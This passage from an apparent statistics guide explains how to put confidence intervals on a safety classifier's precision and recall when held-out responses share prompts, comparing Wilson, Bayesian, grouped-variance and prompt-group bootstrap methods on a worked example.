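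The Bayesian interval in the table uses a uniform prior distribution, which treats every recall from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After 55 catches and 5 misses, the updated distribution is Beta(56, 6). A reader who accepts the prior can say that the true recall has a 95% probability of lying between 0.819 and 0.963. Bowyer and colleagues found the Bayesian interval's coverage as good as Wilson's, but their main simulation favored it by drawing the true values from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. When its prior is correct, a Bayesian interval has the right average coverage by construction. In cases where the prior was wrong, it generally still did at least as well as the Wald interval, which itself performs poorly.

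The recommendations differ only slightly. For 40 examples or fewer, Brown and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval with the Jeffreys prior, which adds half a success and half a failure instead of the uniform prior's one of each. Above 40, they find Wilson, Jeffreys and Agresti-Coull so similar that they suggest Agresti-Coull because it is simple. Anglin makes Agresti-Coull the default for independent texts at any sample size and calls Wilson and Clopper-Pearson "perfectly reasonable alternatives". Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or the Bayesian interval. In the worked example, the lower ends of all these intervals are within about 0.01 of each other, so a developer can pick any of them, ideally before seeing the results.

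### A denominator that is itself random

The Wilson formula treats $n$ as fixed. This can be true for recall, since a team can decide in advance to collect 60 harmful examples. It is not true for precision, because the same classifier might raise 52 or 71 flags on another held-out set of 200.

The formula still works if we condition on the denominator, which means taking the number of flags as given and asking only how many of them are correct. Bowyer and colleagues model the four counts in a confusion matrix as a multinomial draw. Each example independently becomes a true positive, false positive, false negative or true negative, with probabilities $\theta_{TP}$, $\theta_{FP}$, $\theta_{FN}$ and $\theta_{TN}$. Under this model, once we know that there are 60 flags, the number of true positives among them follows a binomial distribution with 60 trials and a success probability of

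$$\frac{\theta_{TP}}{\theta_{TP} + \theta_{FP}}$$

This is the classifier's true precision, so the Wilson formula applies with $n = 60$. If there had been 52 flags, it would apply with $n = 52$. A method with roughly 95% coverage for each possible number of flags also has roughly 95% coverage overall. The same argument works for recall when the number of harmful examples is random. The argument fails only when the denominator is zero, because the ratio is then undefined.

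The multinomial model does not quite fit a held-out set with fixed numbers of harmful and harmless examples, such as the balanced sets that *Bloom* used. If a team had fixed the worked example at 60 harmful and 140 harmless responses, the number of true positives among the flags would no longer be exactly binomial. For independent responses, the standard error of precision would be about 6% smaller than the binomial one, by a large-sample approximation. The Wilson interval for precision would then be slightly too wide, which does no harm, and the interval for recall would not change.

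The Wilson interval still requires independent examples after we condition on the denominator. This means that even if we knew the true recall or precision, knowing the result for one example would not help us predict the result for another. The examples can differ in difficulty, because each random draw from a mixture of easy and hard examples has the same chance of success.

In the worked example, the classifier catches or misses all five responses to a harmful prompt together, so the outcomes used for recall are not independent. The flags used for precision are not independent either, since 55 of the 60 come in blocks of five. The Wilson calculation uses only the totals, so it would give the same interval of 0.819 to 0.964 if the five misses had come from five different prompts. *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples* describes how survey statisticians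 keep the equation but replace $n$ with a smaller effective sample size. Anglin and Bowyer and colleagues each simulated grouped data for which the unadjusted intervals contain the true value less than 95% of the time.

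## Why shared prompts change the uncertainty

All five misses in the worked example come from one prompt, which makes recall less certain than its Wilson interval suggests. The design effect measures this extra uncertainty as the variance of an estimate under grouping divided by the variance it would have if the examples were independent.

### Equal groups

Suppose a held-out set has $k$ harmful prompts with $m$ harmful responses each, or $n = km$ responses in total. Each response scores 1 if the classifier catches it and 0 if it doesn't, so recall is the average score. If the true recall is $p$, a single score has variance $\sigma^2 = p(1-p)$, and the average of $n$ independent scores has variance $\sigma^2/n$.

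The intraclass correlation, written $\rho$, is the correlation between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. It is 1 if all the responses to each prompt agree and 0 if sharing a prompt tells us nothing. One prompt's total is a sum of $m$ scores, so its variance contains $m$ variances of $\sigma^2$ and $m(m-1)$ covariances of $\rho\sigma^2$:

$$\text{Var(prompt total)} = m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2 = m\sigma^2\,[1 + (m-1)\rho]$$

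The prompts are independent of each other, so the variances of their totals add up. Multiplying by $k$ and dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of recall:

$$\text{Var(recall)} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1 + (m-1)\rho]$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect. Dividing $n$ by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent examples that would estimate recall equally well.

We can interpret $\rho$ through a probability. If the classifier misses a share $q$ of harmful responses and has missed one response to a prompt, the chance that it also misses another harmful response to that prompt is $q + \rho(1-q)$. With the miss rate of 0.083 in the worked example, that chance is 0.083 when $\rho = 0$, 0.54 when $\rho = 0.5$ and 1 when $\rho = 1$.

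The table applies the formula to 60 harmful responses, five per prompt. The last column gives the approximate large-sample coverage of a nominal 95% interval that ignores the grouping.

| Intraclass correlation | Design effect | Effective sample size | Coverage if ungrouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 60 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 43 | 90% |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 30 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 20 | 74% |
| 1 | 5.0 | 12 | 62% |

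Even a correlation of 0.1 raises the variance by 40% with five responses per prompt, and would nearly triple it with 20. For recall in the worked example, all five responses to each harmful prompt agree, so $\rho = 1$ and the design effect is 5. The 60 harmful responses therefore carry as much information about recall as 12 independent ones.

Miller splits the variance of a score into two parts, which shows where the correlation comes from. The first part is the variation in expected score between questions, since some are harder than others. The second is the variation of repeated answers to one question around its expected score. The intraclass correlation $\rho$ is the first part's share of the total. In Miller's illustration, the chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, so the two parts are 1/12 and 1/6, and $\rho$ is one third. Sampling two answers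 per question instead of one then cuts the variance of the average by a third, and sampling four cuts it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

As the number of responses per prompt, $m$, grows, $m/[1 + (m-1)\rho]$ approaches $1/\rho$, so the responses to one prompt never provide more information than $1/\rho$ independent responses. In Landesberg's quality scores, 81% of the variance is between prompts, which would correspond to a limit of about 1.2 independent responses per prompt.

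### Unequal groups and random denominators

Prompts rarely contribute equal numbers of harmful responses or flags. A variance formula can account for this by treating precision and recall as ratios of totals over prompts.

For prompt $g$, let $t_g$ be its number of true positives and $d_g$ its contribution to the denominator, meaning its harmful responses for recall or its flagged responses for precision. The estimate is $\hat\theta = \sum t_g / \sum d_g$. If the true value is $\theta$, the error of the estimate is exactly

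$$\hat\theta - \theta = \frac{\sum_g (t_g - \theta d_g)}{\sum_g d_g}$$

The terms in the numerator are independent across prompts and average zero over repeated samples, so the variance of their sum is the sum of their expected squares. Two approximations turn this into something a team can compute. We put the estimate $\hat\theta$ in place of the unknown $\theta$, and we treat the total denominator $D = \sum d_g$ as fixed:

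$$e_g = t_g - \hat\theta\, d_g, \qquad \text{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{\sum_g e_g^2}{D^2}$$

Here $e_g$ is how many more true positives a prompt has than we would expect from its denominator and the overall rate. A prompt with a denominator of zero has an $e_g$ of zero and contributes nothing.

For recall in the worked example, $\hat\theta = 0.917$ and $D = 60$.

- Each of the 11 prompts that the classifier catches has $e = 5 - 0.917 \times 5 = 0.417$.
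- The missed prompt has $e = 0 - 0.917 \times 5 = -4.583$.
- The squares add up to $11 \times 0.174 + 21.007 = 22.917$.
- The variance is $22.917/3600 = 0.00637$, and the standard error is 0.080.

If the 60 responses were independent, the variance would be $0.917 \times 0.083/60 = 0.00127$ and the standard error 0.036. The ratio of the variances is 5.0, which agrees with the formula for equal groups.

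For precision, the 11 caught prompts again have $e = 0.417$. Each of the five prompts with one false alarm has a denominator of 1, so $e = 0 - 0.917 \times 1 = -0.917$. The squares add up to $1.910 + 4.201 = 6.111$, the variance is 0.00170, and the standard error is 0.041. The design effect is only 1.33, and the effective sample size is 45.

Although the Wilson intervals for precision and recall are identical, the standard error of recall is almost twice that of precision when we account for the grouping by prompt. Ignoring the grouping understates the standard error by a factor of 2.2 for recall and 1.15 for precision.

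Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, developed a more general version. They start from each group's four confusion-matrix counts and apply the delta method, which approximates a smooth function of those counts by a linear one near the observed values. For precision and recall, their variance reduces to the sum of squares above. The method also covers the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which equals $2TP/(2TP + FP + FN)$. In the worked example, F1 is also 0.917, with a standard error of 0.048. The method allows any pattern of dependence within a group, provided the groups are independent. It does not cover a metric whose true value is exactly 0 or 1.

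### Miller's clustered standard error

Miller gives a formula for the average score on $n$ questions that come in clusters. If $u_{ci}$ is the score on question $i$ in cluster $c$ minus the average score, the formula is

$$SE^2_{\text{clustered}} = SE^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\,\sum_{i \neq j} u_{ci}\,u_{cj}$$

The first term is the ordinary squared standard error. The second term adds a product for every pair of questions in the same cluster, multiplying one score's deviation from the average by the other's. If scores in a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the average, these products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

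To use the formula for recall, keep only the harmful responses and score each one 1 or 0. For precision, keep only the flagged responses and score the correct flags 1. A prompt's $e_g$ is then the sum of its scores' deviations from the average, and squaring that sum produces every squared deviation and every paired product. The result is therefore the ratio variance again, apart from a factor of $n/(n-1)$ in the first term. (The usual estimate of the variance of scores divides by $n-1$.)

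We can see why recall and precision differ so much in the worked example by writing out the pairs. Five responses form 20 pairs because the formula counts each pair in both orders.

| Contribution to the sum of squares | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Single responses | 4.58 | 4.58 |
| Pairs within the 11 caught prompts | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| Pairs within the missed prompt | 16.81 | none |
| Pairs within the five false-alarm prompts | none | 0 |
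| Total | 22.92 | 6.11 |

Two missed responses to the same prompt are each 0.917 below the average, so the product of their deviations is 0.840, compared with only 0.007 for two caught responses, which are each 0.083 above it. At high recall, nearly all the extra variance comes from pairs of errors that share a prompt. The five false alarms are also errors, but they form no pairs because each is the only flagged response to its prompt.

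### When group size depends on the outcome

In the worked example, replacing this calculation with $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the average group size, overstates the design effect for precision. Sixteen prompts share 60 flags, an average of 3.75 per prompt. The flags on each prompt are either all correct or all wrong, which suggests $\rho = 1$. The formula then gives a design effect of 3.75, almost three times the 1.33 from the ratio variance. A common adjustment for unequal groups uses an average weighted by group size instead, which is 4.67 here and makes the error larger.

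The shortcut fails because the number of flags on a prompt is related to whether they are correct. The correct flags come in fives and the wrong ones come singly. When all the flags on each prompt agree, the ratio variance simplifies to

$$\text{design effect} = (1 - \hat\theta)\, m_{\text{correct}} + \hat\theta\, m_{\text{wrong}}$$

where $m_{\text{correct}}$ and $m_{\text{wrong}}$ are the size-weighted average numbers of flags on prompts with correct and wrong flags. The weights are the reverse of what one might expect. With a precision of 0.917, the size of the groups with wrong flags counts for eleven times as much as the size of the groups with correct ones. The design effect is $0.083 \times 5 + 0.917 \times 1 = 1.33$.

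The shortcut can also understate the uncertainty. Suppose 55 prompts have one correct flag each and a single prompt has five false alarms. Precision is still 55/60, but the design effect is $0.083 \times 1 + 0.917 \times 5 = 4.67$, even though the average number of flags per prompt is only 1.07. A developer who relied on that average would understate the standard error by a factor of about two.

Some relation of this kind is likely in practice. A blatantly harmful prompt may draw harmful responses from all seven models in a corpus like Mishra's, and the classifier probably catches most of them. A prompt that draws one harmful response and six refusals may be harder to judge, but it can add only one miss. In that case, recall would have a smaller design effect than the shortcut suggests. The sum of $e_g^2$ accounts for this automatically and can be computed in a spreadsheet with one row per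 prompt.

### A grouped variance of zero

Grouping can also make the variance smaller. If the classifier misses exactly one of the five responses to each of 12 harmful prompts, recall is 48/60, or 0.80, and the Wilson interval runs from 0.682 to 0.882. But every prompt has $e = 4 - 0.80 \times 5 = 0$, so the grouped variance is zero.

This corresponds to $\rho = -0.25$ in the formula for equal groups. An intraclass correlation is negative when responses to the same prompt agree less often than responses to different prompts. Here, if the classifier misses one response to a prompt, it always catches the other four, and the design effect is $1 + 4 \times (-0.25) = 0$.

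Independent misses would almost never produce this pattern. With a recall of 0.80, the chance of exactly one miss among five independent responses is 0.41, and the chance of this happening for all 12 prompts is about 1 in 45,000. A developer who saw this pattern should look for a cause, which could be that each prompt has one response from each of five models and the classifier always misses the responses from one of them. In that case, 12 new prompts answered by the same five models would again give a recall of 0.80, and the Wilson interval would be wider than it needs to be for recall on those models' responses.

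The grouped variance reflects only differences between the sampled prompts, so a variance of zero doesn't mean that the true recall is exactly 0.80. Suppose the classifier misses every harmful response to a fifth of all harmful prompts and behaves as above on the rest. Its true recall would be 0.64, which is below the lower end of the Wilson interval. About 7% of random samples of 12 prompts would include none of the prompts it always misses, and the grouped variance in those samples would still be zero.

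The recall figure in the original worked example has a similar weakness. The one missed prompt contributes 21.0 of the total sum of squares of 22.9. Without that prompt, the grouped variance would have been zero, and with two such prompts it would have been almost twice as large. With a dozen prompts, the grouped standard error is therefore a rough estimate.

### How much grouping widens intervals on real data

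Miller computed ordinary and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM repeats the same maths questions in ten languages. The design effect is the square of the ratio of the clustered standard error to the ordinary one.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ratio of standard errors | Design effect | Effective sample size |
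|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 9.3 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 1.2 | about 2,890 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 3.5 | about 710 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but a much smaller effective sample size. It has more questions per passage (about 16 against 3), and its scores also seem more alike within a passage. MGSM has equal clusters of ten, so the equal-group formula applies. Its design effect implies an intraclass correlation of about 0.28, which is fairly modest but nearly doubled the standard error.

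Shared prompts had a similar effect in a study of simulated survey respondents. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, Doudkin (2026) had language models answer survey questions as personas. Each persona consisted of four demographic attributes, so a panel of 500 respondents contained 57 to 120 distinct prompts. Bootstrap intervals from resampling prompts were a median of 2.27 times as wide as those from resampling respondents. That corresponds to a design effect of about 5, compared with an average of four to nine respondents per prompt. This is consistent with Doudkin's observation that repeated draws from one prompt were close to deterministic. The metric was a difference in average error between two ways of asking the question, so the exact figure may not carry over to precision or recall.

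The correlation can be even higher when a language model judges the same item repeatedly. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025, revised 2026) asked seven open-weight models whether a candidate answer agreed with a reference answer. Each model judged each of 250 items ten times with each of three versions of the judging prompt. On the half-correct, half-incorrect part of the benchmark, the intraclass correlation was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgments carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Across all the data, treating the ten judgments as independent made the standard error too small by a median factor of about 2.7.

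More judgments would hardly have helped. For the least correlated model under the benchmark's own prompt, Zhang and Martinez calculate that doubling the judgments from 10 to 20 would raise the effective number of judgments only from 1.81 to 1.89. The correlation had no obvious relation to a model's size. The models' own difficulty ratings didn't explain much of it either, so it is hard to adjust for by recording how difficult each item is.

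These were repeated judgments of a single fixed answer. A held-out set with several different responses to each prompt should show less correlation, because the classifier reads different text each time. But the result is a reason not to count ten runs of a language-model classifier on the same example as extra data.

Zhang and Martinez also computed the correlation separately for correct and incorrect answers. A similar separation matters for safety classifiers because most prompts draw either mostly harmful or mostly harmless responses. If a developer pools the two kinds and records whether the classifier flagged each response, responses to the same prompt will look highly correlated simply for that reason. For recall, the relevant correlation is among harmful responses alone.

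Shared prompts sometimes widen the interval only slightly. Suppose 200 harmful responses come from 190 prompts, ten of which have two responses each. If responses to the same prompt always agree, and prompts with two responses are no harder or easier than the others, the design effect is 1.10 and the standard error is 5% larger. None of the measured figures above comes from a safety classifier's precision or recall, so a team has to calculate the design effect from its own prompts.

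### How well the grouped variance works

Hong and colleagues used simulations to compare intervals built from the grouped variance with intervals that treated all observations as independent. Both were calculated as the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For each setting, they generated 2,000 datasets, each with 25 to 200 groups of 100 to 300 observations. Depending on the setting, observations within a group were either all equally correlated with each other or less correlated the farther apart they were, as they might be in a long series of measurements. The equal-correlation settings are closer to a set of responses to one prompt.

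The results below show the coverage of nominal 95% intervals for precision with 25 groups. The two correlation strengths, 0.5 and 0.8, refer to the hidden variables that generate the outcomes, not to the intraclass correlation of the outcomes.

| Share of positive cases | Dependence within groups | Grouped interval | Ungrouped interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Fading, 0.5 | 93.7% | 92.6% |
| 50% | Fading, 0.8 | 93.7% | 80.5% |
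| 50% | Equal, 0.5 | 91.9% | 37.1% |
| 50% | Equal, 0.8 | 91.7% | 23.6% |
| 20% | Fading, 0.5 | 92.6% | 93.0% |
| 20% | Fading, 0.8 | 93.0% | 87.7% |
| 20% | Equal, 0.5 | 85.4% | 44.6% |
| 20% | Equal, 0.8 | 84.8% | 28.1% |

The results for recall and F1 were similar. For F1 with 25 groups, coverage ranged from 85.7% to 93.2% for the grouped interval and from 17.6% to 92.4% for the ungrouped one.

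The ungrouped intervals did worse in the simulation than they would for most safety teams, because the simulated groups were so large. Groups averaged 200 observations, and at that size even a moderate correlation produces a very large design effect. In the equal-correlation setting with half the cases positive, the true standard error of recall was roughly eight times the ungrouped one. If every prompt has exactly five responses, the ungrouped interval's large-sample coverage can't fall below about 62%.

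Adding groups improved the coverage of the grouped interval but not the ungrouped one. For recall with half the cases positive and the stronger equal correlation, grouped coverage was 92.8% with 25 groups and 94.3% with 200. Ungrouped coverage was about 20% with either number. As groups are added, the ungrouped standard error and the true one shrink at the same rate, so the ungrouped interval stays too narrow by the same factor.

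The grouped interval performed poorly with few groups and with rare positive cases. With 25 groups, 20% positive cases and equal correlation, its coverage for precision was only about 85%, even though the dataset contained about 5,000 observations. The number of independent groups matters most, as Hong and colleagues point out, and the worked example has just 12 harmful prompts.

Coverage was much worse when positive cases were rare. Hong and colleagues also simulated data with 1% positive cases, for which they report F1 but not precision or recall. With the stronger equal correlation, the grouped interval for F1 had coverage as low as 41% with 25 groups and only about 80% with 200. The likely reason is that strong correlation concentrates the few positive cases in a small number of groups, and many samples contain too few of those groups to show how much they vary. A random sample of traffic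 with the 3.56% harm rate of the Mishra test set would be closer to this setting than to the balanced one, which is another reason to collect harmful prompts on purpose.

The choice of variance also changed the result in a real dataset. Hong and colleagues evaluated a classifier that recognises physical activities from smartphone sensors, using several hundred observations from each of 25 people. Its average F1 over six activities was 0.774. The 95% interval was 0.765 to 0.782 when they treated the observations as independent and 0.734 to 0.814 when they grouped them by person. Only the first interval lies entirely above their benchmark of 0.755.

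## Running the prompt-group bootstrap

The prompt-group bootstrap accounts for shared prompts without a separate variance formula for each metric, and its intervals can extend further on one side of the estimate than the other.

### The algorithm

1. Make a table with one row per prompt, listing that prompt's true positives, false positives and false negatives.
2. Draw as many rows as the table has, at random and with replacement. Some prompts will appear several times and others not at all.
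3. Add up the three columns over the drawn rows.
4. Compute recall and precision from the totals.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, say 10,000 times.
6. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the 10,000 recalls as the ends of the 95% interval for recall, and do the same for precision.

In pseudocode:

```
table = one row per prompt, with columns TP, FP, FN
repeat 10,000 times:
    sample = draw len(table) rows from table, with replacement
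    TP, FP, FN = column totals of sample
    if TP + FN > 0:  add TP / (TP + FN) to recalls
    else:            add 1 to empty_recall
    if TP + FP > 0:  add TP / (TP + FP) to precisions
    else:            add 1 to empty_precision
recall interval    = 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of recalls
precision interval = 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of precisions
```

If a resample draws a prompt twice, that prompt's examples have to count twice. An easy mistake is to draw a list of prompt identifiers and then select every example whose identifier is on the list, which keeps only one copy of each prompt. The missed prompt in the worked example could then never count more than once, and the interval for recall would be too narrow.

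Statisticians call this method the cluster bootstrap. Field and Welsh (2007), in *Bootstrapping clustered data*, studied it under two models of how clustered data arise. Its variance estimates were consistent under both, meaning that they converge on the true variance as the data grow. A competing method that resamples residuals was consistent under only one. Consistency doesn't guarantee good coverage with a dozen prompts.

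Two recent evaluations applied the same procedure to groups other than prompts. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) gave AI agents three attempts at each question in a benchmark of general-assistant tasks, then resampled the questions 5,000 times, keeping all of each question's attempts together. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in scientific papers and measured recall as the share of those errors that AI reviewers found. They resampled whole papers because several planted errors share a paper, much as several responses share a prompt.

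The number of resamples controls only the random error of the simulation. Davison (2021), in *Bootstrap Methods and their Application*, recommends at least 1,000 for most purposes and considers 5,000 or more feasible in many cases. Results still vary slightly between runs. In the Nguyen study, the best reviewer found 71.6% of the planted errors in 24 papers. The 95% interval is 65.6% to 76.9% in one table and 65.9% to 77.0% in another, probably because the random draws differed. Fixing the random seed makes a run reproducible but does not reduce its random error.

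### Recall by hand

For recall in the worked example, we can replace the simulation with an exact calculation. Recall depends only on the 12 harmful prompts. The classifier catches everything on 11 of them and nothing on the twelfth. Suppose every resample contains exactly 12 harmful prompts. Each draw picks the missed prompt with probability 1/12, so the number of times that prompt appears follows a binomial distribution with 12 trials. Each appearance lowers recall by 1/12.

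| Times the missed prompt appears | Recall | Probability | Probability of this recall or lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.352 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.917 | 0.384 | 0.648 |
| 2 | 0.833 | 0.192 | 0.264 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.058 | 0.072 |
| 4 | 0.667 | 0.012 | 0.014 |
| 5 or more | 0.583 or lower | 0.002 | 0.002 |

The 2.5th percentile is 0.75, the lowest recall whose entry in the last column is at least 0.025. The 97.5th percentile is 1.00, because more than a third of resamples leave out the missed prompt. The 95% interval for recall is therefore 0.75 to 1.00, compared with 0.819 to 0.964 from the Wilson formula.

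The lower end drops because the five misses now come and go together. The standard deviation of recall in the table is 0.080, which matches the grouped standard error from the variance formula and is more than twice the 0.036 for independent responses. (This comparison is a useful check on any bootstrap code.)

The upper end rises partly for the same reason and partly because the two methods treat high values differently. The Wilson interval contains the true recalls that the score test would not reject, and the test always rejects a recall of 1 if there is even one miss. The bootstrap interval shows how recall varies over redraws. Many redraws leave out the one prompt that all five misses came from, so their recall is 1 and the interval's upper end is 1.00. The true recall is still below 1, because the classifier did miss harmful responses.

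With so few possible values, the percentiles are also coarse. The interval from 0.75 to 1.00 contains 98.6% of the resamples, not the nominal 95%. A 90% interval would have the same limits, because the 5th percentile is also 0.75. If a team changes the confidence level and the limits don't move, the cause is probably this coarseness, not a bug.

### Fixing the mix of prompts or letting it vary

The algorithm above redraws all 40 prompts together, so the number of harmful prompts varies between resamples. It is between 7 and 18 in about 96% of them. When a resample contains only 7 harmful prompts, two copies of the missed one are enough to lower recall to 5/7, or 0.714.

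This reduces the lower limit for recall slightly, from 0.750 to 8/11, or 0.727. In an exact calculation, 2.4% of resamples have a recall below 0.727, just under the 2.5% needed to push the limit lower, so about a quarter of simulations with 10,000 resamples would give a limit of 0.722 or 0.714 instead. With 100,000 resamples, about 2% would.

The alternative is to stratify by redrawing the two kinds of prompt separately, so that every resample has 12 harmful and 28 harmless prompts. Davison and Hinkley (1997) describe how to resample several independent samples this way in *Further Ideas*, a chapter of their bootstrap textbook. Nguyen and colleagues also stratified in another part of their study, which tested whether AI reviewers write more comments on weak papers than on strong ones. They redrew the weak and strong papers separately and kept the size of each group fixed.

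The choice matters more for precision, because precision depends on how common harmful prompts are. These are the exact 95% limits for the worked example:

| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 0.819 to 0.964 | 0.819 to 0.964 |
| Bootstrap, all 40 prompts together | 0.727 to 1.000 | 0.800 to 0.980 |
| Bootstrap, 12 harmful and 28 harmless | 0.750 to 1.000 | 0.849 to 0.980 |

When the mix is fixed, the bootstrap interval for precision is slightly narrower than the Wilson interval, with a width of 0.131 compared with 0.145. The five false alarms come from five different prompts, so grouping adds little uncertainty. Stratifying also removes the uncertainty about how many harmful prompts the set contains.

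The resampling should follow how the team collected the prompts. If the team set out to gather 12 harmful and 28 harmless prompts, it should stratify, redrawing 12 from the harmful group and 28 from the harmless group. If it picked 40 prompts and found after labelling that 12 drew harmful responses, it should redraw all 40 together, because another 40 prompts might have produced a different number. Teams that collect prompts by category can stratify by the intended category, even if some "harmful" prompts draw only refusals.

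### Pooled counts or an average over prompts

Step 3 adds up the counts before dividing. A developer could instead compute each prompt's precision and average the results. In the worked example, 11 prompts have a precision of 1 and five have a precision of 0, so the average is 11/16, or 0.688, while the pooled precision is 0.917.

The pooled figure is the chance that a randomly chosen flag is correct. The average is the chance that a flag is correct when we first choose a flagged prompt at random and then one of its flags. In this example, both methods give the same recall because every harmful prompt has five harmful responses.

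Averaging over prompts can make sense when the number of responses per prompt only reflects how the data was collected. Some BeaverTails prompts have three responses and others have six or more, and there is no obvious reason to give the larger groups twice the weight. But people normally use precision and recall to mean the pooled figures, and the Wilson interval applies to those. The bootstrap works for either definition, provided every resample uses the same one as the point estimate. Reporting an interval for the average next to a pooled estimate of 0.917 would be badly misleading.

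### One stage or two

In a two-stage bootstrap, the developer redraws prompts with replacement, then does the same for the responses within each chosen prompt. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's guide *Applied Nonparametric Bootstrap with Hierarchical and Correlated Data* explains the idea with measurements on patients in several hospitals. Its general advice is to make the resampling resemble the process that generated the data. That seems to favour two stages, since a new held-out set would contain both new prompts and new responses.

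Redrawing responses within each redrawn prompt counts some of the uncertainty twice. Prompts differ from each other partly because each has only a few randomly generated responses, so redrawing whole prompts already includes that randomness, and redrawing responses adds it again. Robinson (2013), in *bootstrapping respecting subject level information*, a post to a mailing list for users of the statistical language R, reports that Davison and Hinkley recommend resampling subjects but not the observations within them. Ren, Lai and colleagues (2010), in *Nonparametric bootstrapping for hierarchical data*, also favour redrawing only the highest level.

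In the worked example, as with the closed menu of prompts, redrawing responses within a prompt changes precision but not recall. A second stage that redraws responses would therefore leave the recall interval unchanged but raise the standard error of precision from 0.041 to about 0.051 when all 40 prompts are redrawn.

Resampling in two stages can make sense when groups are few and large. In *Stratified Bootstrap question*, another post to that mailing list, Hesterberg prefers to resample both clinics and patients when there are few clinics, many patients in each, and probably little difference between clinics. With so few clinics, resampling them alone tends to underestimate the variance, and the variance added by the second stage can help correct this.

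Anglin found something similar in simulations of text classifiers with a true metric of 0.90. With 20 people who each wrote about 30 texts, the one-stage bootstrap had coverage of 0.917 and the two-stage bootstrap 0.947. With about three texts per person, the one-stage bootstrap was enough, and the two-stage bootstrap gave intervals wider than necessary. Both versions included a small correction for samples with few errors. Most held-out sets for safety classifiers have only a few responses per prompt, which is closer to the second setting, so the one-stage bootstrap is the better default.

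### Percentile limits or BCa limits

The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles work best when the resampled values are spread symmetrically around the point estimate. The BCa interval (bias-corrected and accelerated) chooses different percentiles to allow for bias and skewness. Davison gives the formula. To find which percentile to use as a limit, compute

$$\alpha' = \Phi\left(w + \frac{w + z}{1 - a(w + z)}\right)$$

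with $z = -1.96$ for the lower limit and $z = 1.96$ for the upper one. Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. The bias term $w$ comes from the share of resamples at or below the point estimate, and is zero if that share is one half. The acceleration $a$ measures how lopsided the influence of individual prompts is. If both are zero, we get the ordinary percentiles back.

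The adjustment can be large. In Davison's example, two measurements on 37 people have a correlation of 0.509. The percentile interval for this correlation runs from -0.047 to 0.758, and the BCa interval runs from 0.053 to 0.792.

With few prompts, ties make the adjustment unreliable. For recall in the worked example, with the number of harmful prompts fixed at 12, $a$ is -0.145 because the one missed prompt lowers recall much more than any other prompt raises it. The bias term depends on how we count the ties, which are the 38.4% of resamples whose recall exactly equals the point estimate.

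- If we count all of them as "at or below", the share is 0.648 and $w$ is 0.38. The lower limit is then the 4.7th percentile, which is 0.75 again.
- If we count half of them, a common way to handle ties, the share is 0.456 and $w$ is -0.11. The lower limit is then the 0.1th percentile, which is 0.583.

So two reasonable programs could report lower limits of 0.75 and 0.58 for the same data. In Anglin's simulations with independent examples, BCa improved on plain percentiles but still had problems when samples were small and the true value was high. For a held-out set with a few dozen prompts, plain percentiles are easier to check and explain. BCa is more worthwhile with hundreds of prompts, when recall can take many different values.

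### Resamples with an empty denominator

Recall is undefined in a resample that contains no harmful examples. The probability of such a resample is less than one in a million in the worked example, but it becomes a problem when harmful prompts are rare. About 8.5% of the prompts in the Mishra corpus got a harmful response from at least one model, so a random set of 40 would include three or four such prompts. If there are three, 4.4% of resamples will contain none of them.

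Recall is undefined in resamples with no harmful examples, so these need an explicit rule. Setting their recall to 0 would put the lower limit at 0, since they make up more than 2.5% of all resamples. Setting it to 1 would be just as arbitrary and could raise the upper limit. Anglin excludes them, which is sensible, but the interval then describes only held-out sets with at least one harmful example.

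Some software drops undefined values without a warning, so the code should count them, as the pseudocode does, and the developer should report the count next to the interval. Stratifying prevents undefined recall if every prompt in the harmful group has at least one harmful response. Precision can still be undefined, because a classifier that rarely flags anything may flag nothing in some resamples.

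### Intervals for F1

F1 is $2TP/(2TP + FP + FN)$. Because it counts true positives twice, it is not a number of successes divided by a number of trials, so the Wilson formula does not apply to it directly.

When examples are independent, we can get around this by using $J = TP/(TP + FP + FN)$, which is an ordinary proportion. F1 equals $2J/(1 + J)$, so we can compute a Wilson interval for $J$ and convert its ends to F1. In the worked example, $J$ is 55/65, and the converted interval for F1 is 0.850 to 0.955. Like the Wilson intervals for precision and recall, this interval doesn't account for the grouping.

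The prompt-group bootstrap needs only one more line of code to compute F1 from the same totals. With 12 harmful and 28 harmless prompts in each resample, the exact 95% limits are 0.804 and 0.984, around a point estimate of 0.917. The variance formula from Hong and colleagues also accounts for grouping, but an interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors has an upper limit of 1.01, and F1 cannot exceed 1.

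Combining the ends of the separate intervals for precision and recall does not give a good interval for F1. The lower ends, 0.849 and 0.750, give an F1 of 0.796, which is a little too low because precision and recall seldom reach their lower limits in the same resample.

The bootstrap interval for F1 is also unreliable with small samples. In Anglin's simulations with 30 to 100 independent texts, a tenth of them positive, coverage of the plain percentile interval rarely reached even 0.90.

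### Comparing two classifiers on the same prompts

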